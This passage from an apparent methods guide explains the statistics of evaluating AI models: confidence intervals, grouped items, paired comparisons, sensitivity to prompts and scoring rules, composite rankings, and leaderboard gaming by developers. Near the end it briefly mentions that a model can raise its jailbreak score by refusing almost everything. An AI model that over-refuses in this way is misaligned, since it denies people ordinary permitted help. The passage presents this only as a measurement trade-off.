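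DeepSeek's spread may not measure sensitivity to wording. A spread of 91.6 points means its worst accuracy was at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The model normally reasons before it answers, so the evaluation's 32-token limit probably cut off many responses before they reached an answer. If so, this one scoring failure would have changed nearly every cell in the column.

Fixed endpoints avoid this problem. A score of 0 can stand for random guessing or total failure, and 1 for a perfect score, whichever models are in the table.

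### The error bar on one score

For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is:

**SE** = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The 95% confidence interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A score of 80% on 136 items, the number of families in Humanity's First Exam, has a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval of about ±7 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

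This formula fails on small tests and when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives 100% ± 0, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

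The choice of formula matters much more for rare failures than for a score of 80% on 136 items, where the Wilson interval is 73% to 86% and the usual one is 73% to 87%. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 1%. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

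For an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day, a 1% limit on the failure rate still allows ten failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The runs must also be independent, so ten runs on each of 30 requests do not count as 300 independent runs.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on the wider population

An error bar has to refer to one of NIST's two kinds of accuracy, which it calls "benchmark accuracy" (on the fixed questions) and "generalized accuracy" (on the wider population). Two sources of variation affect them:

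**Generalized SE²** = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs of a task) / (n × K)

Here *K* is the number of runs per task. Benchmark accuracy has only the second term, because its tasks are fixed. Agents A and B, each with 80% accuracy on 100 tasks, show the difference:

| | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, one run per task | 80% ± 0 | 80% ± 8 |
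| Agent A, five runs per task | 80% ± 0 | 80% ± 8 |
| Agent B, one run per task | 80% ± 8 | 80% ± 8 |
| Agent B, five runs per task | 80% ± 3.5 | 80% ± 3.5 |

A solves the same 80 tasks every time, so running it again gives no information about how it would do on other tasks. More runs would narrow both of B's intervals, because B's results vary only between runs.

NIST compared ways of calculating these intervals with data from 22 models on three benchmarks. The simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but more runs per question can narrow them. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrows them further. The GLMM treats the log-odds of success as the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 60% chance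 on one of difficulty 1.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data. The GLMM also estimates how hard each question is, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents as a further benefit. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. Surprising estimates can help reviewers find faulty questions like those in τ-bench.

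The interval for generalized accuracy is valid for the retailer only if the test items resemble a random sample of its customers' future requests. Benchmark writers rarely sample at random, so the reported error bar usually understates the uncertainty about performance in use.

### Related items

Items that share a passage, a template or a customer tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. If items come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error is √[1 + (m − 1)r] times what it would be for unrelated items.

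The 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam come in families of four. At 80% accuracy, treating the prompts as unrelated gives a margin of error of ±3.4 points. A correlation of 0.3 within families would raise the margin to ±4.6, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to ±6.7, the same as for 136 unrelated prompts. Counting all six runs of each prompt as separate items would give a misleading margin of ±1.4.

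Miller measured the effect on real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large after he allowed for the grouping. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large, and on a third test it was only 1.1 times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjustment still gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate at every test size.

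### Two models on the same items

Two error bars can overlap even though one model is clearly better. If both models attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, so that tasks that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first model solved and *c* the number that only the second solved:

**Gap** = (b − c) / n

**SE of the gap** = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

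Take two models that score 80% and 76% on the same 500 tasks:

| Comparison | Only the first solves | Only the second solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the results as unrelated | | | 4.0 ± 5.1 points |
| Same tasks, few disagreements | 40 | 20 | 4.0 ± 3.0 points |
| Same tasks, many disagreements | 80 | 60 | 4.0 ± 4.6 points |

Only the second row is good evidence that the first model is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models with similar accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions, so pairing usually helps. Evaluators should publish results for each task, since nobody can calculate *b* and *c* from the two models' average scores.

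Sometimes the totals are enough to show whether a change is statistically significant. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests whether models can find hidden patterns in tables of data. With an added analysis tool, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 112 to 115 correct answers out of 140. Even if the tool fixed three answers and spoiled none, an equally one-sided result would occur by chance a quarter of the time. Claude Fable 5 went from 94 to 115, which is significant whatever the mix of fixed and spoiled answers, provided the questions are independent.

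Counting wins across benchmarks is a poor substitute for these tests. In an example Miller invented, one model trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks and leads by 2.5 points on a third. Only the 2.5-point lead is significant, partly because that benchmark has 5,000 questions.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions a comparison needs. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions if the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. However, with that correlation, the variance he uses should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which lowers the answer to about 730. Both numbers assume no variation between runs. Under his assumptions about that variation, the evaluator would need about 1,020 questions with ten runs each, or 3,630 with one run each.

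### False findings in a large matrix

The retailer's three models form three pairs, so comparing each pair on all six columns makes 18 comparisons. If the models were equally good at everything, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of looking significant. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 60%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, and aims to keep the average share of false findings among the reported ones below 5%:

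1. Calculate a p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last one that is no larger than its position in the list × 0.05 / 18.
4. Report that comparison and all those above it.

If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.010 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05, this method keeps four findings and the Bonferroni correction keeps one.

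The evaluator has to decide which comparisons count before seeing the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others exploratory. A buyer who only wants to compare candidates with the current model can use Dunnett's test, which needs fewer comparisons than testing every pair. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare models on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and could not distinguish four models from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A larger test might have found a difference, so this result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

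### Settings that change the verdict

Error bars cover only random variation, and changes to the prompt or the scoring software can move a score much further. Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on five benchmarks, using five prompt variants. Each combination used 500 examples, which were the same for every model. The main results come from five models trained to follow instructions.

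Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy for all five of these models on both AG News and SST-2, by 6.1 to 47.1 points. On the two reasoning benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 6.3, depending on the model, and the researchers treat this as no effect. They suggest that a model may try to continue a lone sentence instead of classifying it. They did not test this explanation, and the wording changed along with the position in at least the reasoning prompts. Unreadable answers may also explain part of the loss, since Mistral-7B's 43.4% on SST-2 was below the guessing rate.

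The scoring rule had an even larger effect. For ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, one prompt asked the models to reason first, and the researchers scored the replies in three ways. The first, strict rule accepted an answer only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. The second rule searched the reply for phrases such as "the correct answer is". The third rule gave the reply back to the model and made it add a single letter.

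| Model | Other prompts | Strict rule | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

The strict rule ranks Gemma first, although Gemma did worst with the other prompts. Qwen comes fourth, last or first depending on the method, because it sometimes repeated letters until it reached the length limit, which caused errors in the phrase search. Karmakar and Chatterjee call the strict rule a defect in their own software, so the result shows that such an error could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model, but not how common such errors are.

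Measured calibration depends on how the evaluator calculates confidence. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a 30% probability to the letter A as its next token, 10% to the other three letters combined, and the remaining 60% to words such as "The". Its raw confidence in A is 30%, but its confidence among the valid letters is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, switching between these definitions changed the calibration error by an average of 14.9 percentage points. The largest change was from 89.1% to 6.6%.

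Those figures used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to mark it. With one rule for both, the average change was 11.4 points and the median was 1.7, so the choice of rules usually matters little but occasionally determines the result.

When asked to state their confidence in words on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, the five models gave average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, which was only 16–29%. Software also has to find a number in each reply. After one SST-2 prompt, it found one in only 0.2% of Mistral's replies when the confidence question asked for a decimal, and in 32.4% when it asked for a percentage. After the other ordinary prompts, it found a decimal at least 94% of the time. Averaging over prompts would hide the near-total failure on one of them.

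The audit also found no reliable link between a model's size and its sensitivity to wording. Correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, but with only ten models, the audit could easily have missed a moderate link.

### What to record for each cell

Few published results include enough detail to check for such problems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in a database. Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% had no record of at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum length of a reply. Some of the missing settings may be available in sources the database doesn't cover.

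In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues' threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of those differences could be due to chance, but nobody can tell which without the settings.

A cell in the retailer's matrix might have this record behind it:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
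| Result | 83.0% ± 4.2, allowing for repeated runs of each request |
| Model version and provider | Exact version name, test dates, developer's own service, no known compression |
| Prompt | Full text, including where the instruction sits |
| Number of runs | 8 runs on each of 200 requests, spread over five days |
| Reasoning effort and limits | High effort, 16,000 tokens, default temperature |
| Tools and safeguards | Order database and refund tool, no internet access, safeguards on |
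| Grader and its error rate | Code checks amounts; an AI judge checks explanations, passing 4% of bad ones and failing 3% of good ones in a human-checked sample |
| Invalid answers | 1.2% of runs, counted as failures |
| Refusals | 0.8% of runs, counted as failures |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why several of these entries matter. Two providers can serve the same model with different compression or input length limits, and answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Internet access may let a model look up the answers. The guidance also tells evaluators to adjust prompts on items that don't count toward the final score, record the version of the test code, and keep the full logs. With full logs, evaluators can rescore old replies if a scoring rule turns out to be faulty,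 as Karmakar and Chatterjee did.

The grader's error rate matters because a lenient grader narrows the gaps between models. If it passes a share *s* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones:

**Observed score** = s × true accuracy + w × (1 − true accuracy)

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers (*s*) and 40% of wrong ones (*w*), models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 73% and 84%, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to 11. An evaluator who knows both rates can calculate the true accuracy as (observed score − *w*) / (*s* − *w*). The evaluator should estimate the rates separately for each model, from a sample of its answers, because a grader may be more lenient towards one model's style.

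Invalid answers and refusals need separate counts because they have different remedies, and because how an evaluator counts them can change which of two close models ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 84% with no invalid answers and another scores 80% with 6% invalid. If the evaluator excludes invalid answers, the second model leads by 85% to 84%.

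## Combining the measurements into a decision

One model rarely leads every column of a finished matrix, so the buyer usually needs a rule for choosing. Two reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same matrix.

### Four models under different rules

The four models in this example have aiXamine scores for adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness, privacy and willingness to answer harmless requests. Higher scores are better in every row. Deniz and colleagues shortened some model names, so the table gives the versions they tested. Newer models have superseded all four.

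| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 71.6 | 77.2 | 61.6 | 62.6 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 90.2 | 70.3 | 98.5 | 51.4 |
| Privacy | 69.4 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| Harmless requests answered | 87.9 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| *Plain mean* | 79.8 | 76.8 | **80.3** | 74.9 |
| *Geometric mean* | **79.2** | 76.0 | **79.2** | 72.5 |
| *Mean win rate* | 50% | **54%** | 42% | **54%** |
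| *Worst column* | **69.4** | 65.1 | 61.6 | 51.4 |

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes that a gain in one column offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 wins by half a point. Raising the weight of adversarial robustness from 25% to 29%, and reducing the others equally, puts GPT-5 mini ahead. Equal weights also don't give the columns equal influence. The jailbreak scores span 47 points and the harmless-request scores only 12, so jailbreak robustness separates the models far more.

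A weighted mean works well when somebody knows what each failure costs. If turning away an honest customer costs the retailer $2 and a wrong payment costs $100, weighting the two failure rates by those amounts estimates the expected cost. Most published weights are not based on known costs.

The geometric mean of four columns is the fourth root of the product of their scores. It treats equal percentage changes as equal, so a rise from 50 to 55 counts as much as one from 90 to 99. This penalises uneven models and puts GPT-5 mini ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 79.23 to 79.18, a gap too small to be meaningful. A single zero makes the whole score zero, even if it comes from a very small test. But the penalty for other low scores is mild. A model with 100 in three columns and 20 in the fourth gets about the same result as one with 67 in all four.

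Mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the columns, with a tie counting as half. It ignores the size of the gaps between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first under the plain mean but last under mean win rate, partly because it trails GPT-4o by a single point on adversarial robustness. The result also depends on which models are in the table. Without GPT-4o, the other three would tie at 50%.

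Judging each model by its worst column favours GPT-5 mini. This rule suits a product whose attackers will look for the weakest point. However, it treats 70 on a privacy test as equal to 70 on a jailbreak test, so one unusually hard test can decide the result. It would also rank a model with 70 in every column above GPT-5 mini, even though GPT-5 mini scores 20 points higher on resisting jailbreaks.

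A buyer who ranks models by privacy and uses the other columns only to break ties would choose GPT-4o. Even a tiny lead in privacy would then outweigh GPT-4o's jailbreak score of 51.4.

Minimum thresholds remove every model that scores below any of them. With thresholds of 85 for jailbreak robustness and 65 for privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 remain. Raising the privacy threshold to 70 removes GPT-5 mini, which misses it by 0.6 points. A small and possibly random difference can therefore decide whether a model near a threshold is removed, while how far a model exceeds a threshold makes no difference. This method may also leave several models, or none.

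One model dominates another if it is no worse in any column and better in at least one. Checking for dominance requires no weights or common scale, but none of these four models dominates another. If the columns were unrelated, the chance that one of two equally good models dominates the other would be 1 in 8 with four columns and 1 in 256 with nine. Dominance is more useful for removing weak candidates. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on all nine aiXamine properties, so a buyer who cares only about those properties can drop the older model.

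### How much the weights matter

Deniz and colleagues defined six user profiles, each with its own weights for the nine properties, and re-ranked the 15 models with the highest plain means:

| Profile | Properties with extra weight | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | GPT-5 mini |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety alignment | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 mini |
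| Customer chatbot | Fairness, over-refusal, out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak robustness, over-refusal | GPT-5 mini |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o |

Switching from one profile to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o ranked first for research and 14th for code. GPT-5 mini never ranked below third, which makes it a safer choice for a buyer who is unsure which weights to use.

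The researchers chose the weights and call them only one reasonable version. A profile's name can also mislead. The retailer's agent is a customer chatbot, but the winner under the customer chatbot profile scored only 70.3 for jailbreak robustness. An agent that pays refunds needs more protection against manipulation than one that only answers questions.

They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. This is a demanding test because a typical set gives nearly a third of the total weight to one property. One of the four models with the highest plain means still came first in 82% of cases, although eight models came first at least once. Across all the models in the study, a ranking from random weights disagreed with the equal-weight ranking on about 11% of pairs. That figure is lower than 27% partly because it includes many weak models, which rank low under almost any weights. A plain mean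 is therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose among the strong ones.

### Rankings that depend on the other candidates

Rules that use only the order within each column avoid the problem of different scales, but they have a problem of their own. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat benchmarks as elections in which tasks vote on models. In one of their examples, nine tasks rank three models, P, Q and R, before a fourth model, S, arrives:

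| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after adding S |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S is added, P and Q each win ten comparisons and tie for first. Adding S puts Q ahead by 19 wins to 16, even though P and Q keep the same order on every task and P ranks above Q on six of the nine.

Counting majorities for each pair would avoid this, since S has no effect on a comparison between P and Q. But the majorities run in a circle: P beats Q by 6–3, Q beats R by 7–2, and R beats P by 5–4. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such failure is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of votes:

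- It always gives a consistent ranking.
- It ranks one candidate above another if every voter does.
- It lets no single voter decide everything.
- It ranks any two candidates using only the voters' orders of those two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but Zhang and Hardt found that they can be unstable too. They simulated replacing some of a task's answer labels with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order, which reduces the task's influence on the average. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would alter the overall ranking most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the best models differed greatly from task to task, the combination they found reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, the figure was 11%.

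These are worst cases, and the search could randomise almost all of a task's labels. When it had to leave at least half of them intact, it reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Still, across seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that use win rates, the overall ranking was easier to change when the tasks disagreed more. The builder of an evaluation matrix removes duplicate columns on purpose. The remaining columns disagree more, so any single ranking of the models becomes less stable.

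HELM, the large early matrix, used mean win rate for its headline ranking. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, examined its results for 37 models and found that removing one low-ranked model could change the leader. They also randomly resampled HELM's 16 core scenarios many times, allowing repeats, and neighbouring models at the top swapped places in about 22% of the draws. Counting each dataset separately, instead of grouping datasets into scenarios, reduced this to 14%. By contrast, using only a tenth of the questions in each scenario barely changed the ranking. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore cut questions before kinds of task.

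Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, are more optimistic about majority voting. They took HELM's results for MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters. When they searched for circles, they found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The share fell to 81% when one accuracy measure was combined with two efficiency measures, because these measures disagree more.

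When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they suggest that the buyer take the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it, and choose from that shortlist according to the application. In tests on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 others had one model that beat all the rest. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model.

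Majority voting doesn't narrow the choice among the four aiXamine models. GPT-5 mini ties 2–2 with each of the others, so the shortlist contains all four. The method also ignores the size of each gap, which a buyer usually cares about.

### The best case for one number

A manager who has to approve or reject a model may have no time to interpret ten columns. A formula fixed in advance also leaves less room for choosing whichever column supports a favourite. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose such a formula, the Composite Reliability Score:

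**Composite Reliability Score** = (C + R + U) / 3

- **C** = 1 − the model's calibration error / the largest calibration error among the models
- **R** = the share of its accuracy that the model keeps when the questions contain typos, paraphrases or misleading synonyms
- **U** = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5, where AUROC measures how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones

Researchers scored ten open models on five sets of questions. Mistral-8x22B came first with 0.81 and Falcon-7B came last with 0.52. They then tried giving half the total weight to calibration, and separately to robustness. They report that the top three and bottom three models kept the same order both times, and conclude that the score is stable under reasonable changes of weight.

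Different weights could not have changed most of those places. Mistral-8x22B has the best score in all three components, and the bottom three models have the three lowest scores in every component, in the same order each time. Only second and third place could change, and those two models' composite scores, calculated from the published components, are within 0.003 of each other when calibration has half the weight. When the columns agree, a composite is stable, but dominance already identifies the best and worst models. The four aiXamine models are a harder test because their columns disagree.

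Salla and colleagues also turn the score into a decision. A model that scores at least 0.8 is suitable for use with minimal supervision, one between 0.6 and 0.8 needs human oversight, and one below 0.6 is unsuitable where safety is critical. These tiers are less stable than the ranking. Mistral-8x22B is the only model in the top tier, and the robustness weighting lowers its score to 0.79, which would put it in the middle tier.

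The published numbers also contain errors. Falcon-7B's three components average 0.31, but its published score is 0.52. Mistral-7B's components average 0.58 rather than the published 0.63, and the corrected score would move it to the lowest tier. Mistral-8x22B had a calibration error of 0.031 against a worst of 0.062, so the formula gives it a calibration score of 0.50, but the table lists 0.91. Anyone using the score should recalculate it from the raw measurements.

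The formula also has no term for accuracy, so a model that answers 30% of questions correctly could score close to 1 if its accuracy didn't change with the wording and its confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The composite could serve as a summary beside the other columns, including accuracy, but it can't replace them.

### Rare failures that cause serious harm

Suppose two agents differ in only two columns:

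| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions resisted | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 95.0% |

A percentage point has very different consequences in the two columns, and a plain mean ignores this. D has the higher mean because it scores 1.0 point above C on harmless requests and only 0.9 below it on attacks. In 1,000 attacks, C would make one fraudulent payment and D would make ten. In 1,000 harmless requests, D would turn away ten fewer customers than C, but an employee could have helped those customers instead.

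Weighting each failure by its cost would fix this example, since the retailer caps refunds at $200. It works less well when nobody can put a reasonable price on the harm, as with a leak of customers' medical details. The frequency of rare failures is also hard to estimate. A test with one serious failure could easily have had none or three, and a large weight would magnify that random error. Failures can also become more common after release, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly.

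Serious failures should therefore have a maximum allowed rate, and a system that exceeds it should be rejected however well it does on other measures. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. The upper end of the confidence interval has to be within the limit, not just the observed rate, so 100 runs without a failure are too few to meet a limit of 1%.

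### Ways to make a model look better than it is

The easiest trick is to choose the columns after seeing the results. Each of the four models in the aiXamine example has the highest average on some pair of columns:

| Columns averaged | Winner |
|---|---|
| Adversarial and jailbreak robustness | GPT-5 mini |
| Adversarial robustness and harmless requests | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Jailbreak robustness and privacy | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
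| Privacy and harmless requests | GPT-4o |

The developer of any of these models could truthfully advertise its first place on a two-part benchmark. A buyer can prevent this kind of selective scoring in its own evaluation by writing down the columns, weights and thresholds before testing and reporting every column afterwards.

Another trick is to make many attempts and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's score from these votes. It let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release.

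Choosing the best of several scores also selects for luck. If identical copies of a model are each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The best of ten will be about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20.

To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

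LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places from noise alone.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to interpret because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

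Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. An 11-point gain from 50 versions is consistent with a random error of about 5 points, even if the versions are equally good. The larger figures imply a spread of 27 to 65 points, which would have to include real differences. LMArena thinks it is good for the arena to help a company find its best version. That is reasonable as long as votes reflect what users need. But a company with 27 attempts still has an advantage over one with a single attempt, even if its models are no better on average.

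New votes remove the luck because they played no part in choosing the winner. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough post-release votes. Companies may still test several versions, and only they receive the private results. The programmer Simon Willison had objected to the operators' first replies because unpublished scores hide how well a company builds models in general, and the 2026 rules don't change that.

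The same problem can arise inside a firm. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 runs without a failure. If a team tests ten versions of an agent that each fail this often, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass and can be released. The team should test the chosen version again on new tasks and record how many versions it tried.

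Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on prompts similar to the test's. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of arena data from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts similar to the arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that arena scores would rise as much.

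The arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the arena.

A matrix makes this kind of training harder if some of its columns trade off against each other. A developer can raise a jailbreak score by making the model refuse almost everything, but the model's over-refusal score will then fall. Hidden test tasks also help, especially if they include new kinds of attack. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within jailbreak tests, compared with 14 points for OOD robustness. Passing well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar ones.

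### Whether the scores predict failures in use

Varying the weights shows only whether a ranking is stable. A ranking could stay the same under every choice of weights and still put the wrong model first.

The proposals for combining scores do not establish whether a better combined score means fewer failures in use. Salla and colleagues did not compare their three tiers with failures in real products, so the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.6 are judgements rather than measured risk levels. Deniz and colleagues based their profiles on regulatory and operational guidelines, and did not check whether the model that ranked first for healthcare causes fewer problems in hospitals.

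A direct test would score several models before release, count their failures in similar jobs afterwards, and check whether the models with better scores failed less often. This would need many deployments, because with ten models even a correlation of 0.6 between scores and failures would not be statistically significant. Firms also use models differently, and a firm that gives its best model the hardest work could make that model look unreliable.

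A single firm can run a smaller version of the test on its own product. The agent processes real requests while employees make the actual decisions, and the firm compares the agent's answers with theirs. Suppose the retailer's matrix predicts wrong refund amounts in 2% of cases. The retailer should expect about 20 errors in 1,000 requests, though anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. If it finds 45, the test tasks were easier than the real work or the conditions differed, and the retailer should revise the matrix before trusting its other columns. A result near 20 would support that one prediction, but it would provide little evidence about attacks that nobody attempted during the trial.

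### Setting thresholds and retesting

The retailer can combine these rules in the following order:

1. **Set limits before testing.** Start from the number of failures the business can accept. If the agent will handle 1,000 refunds a day and the retailer can accept two wrong payments a day, the limit is 0.2%.
2. **Work out how much testing the limit requires.** Showing a failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent runs without a failure, or about 2,400 with one failure. If that is too expensive, employees can keep approving payments until the agent has built up a long enough record on real requests.
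3. **Sort the models into three groups.** A model passes if its whole confidence interval is within the limit and fails if its whole interval is outside. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the model needs more runs or more supervision.
4. **Remove dominated models.** Include price and speed as columns, and ignore differences that are within the margin of error.
5. **Choose among the rest by expected cost.** Where costs are unknown, try several reasonable sets of weights. If the winner keeps changing, the matrix can't separate the finalists, and a trial on real requests is a better way to choose.
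6. **Confirm the choice on new tasks.** Use tasks that played no part in selecting or adjusting the model, and apply the same limits.

A pass applies only to the configuration the retailer tested. A new model version, prompt, tool or safeguard needs another test, even when the developer reports an overall improvement. Deniz and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o but 21.7 points lower for privacy. GPT-5 mini is smaller as well as newer, but a firm might make that switch to save money. Privacy scores also fell by more than a point in four of the other six model families they compared across generations.

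After any change, the retailer should rerun every test that has a limit and compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. It should also add some new tasks each time, in case developers have trained on the old ones. Model providers can update a model without telling their customers, so the retailer should also run a smaller test on a fixed schedule. It should keep the old version available until the new one passes, so it can switch back if results get worse.
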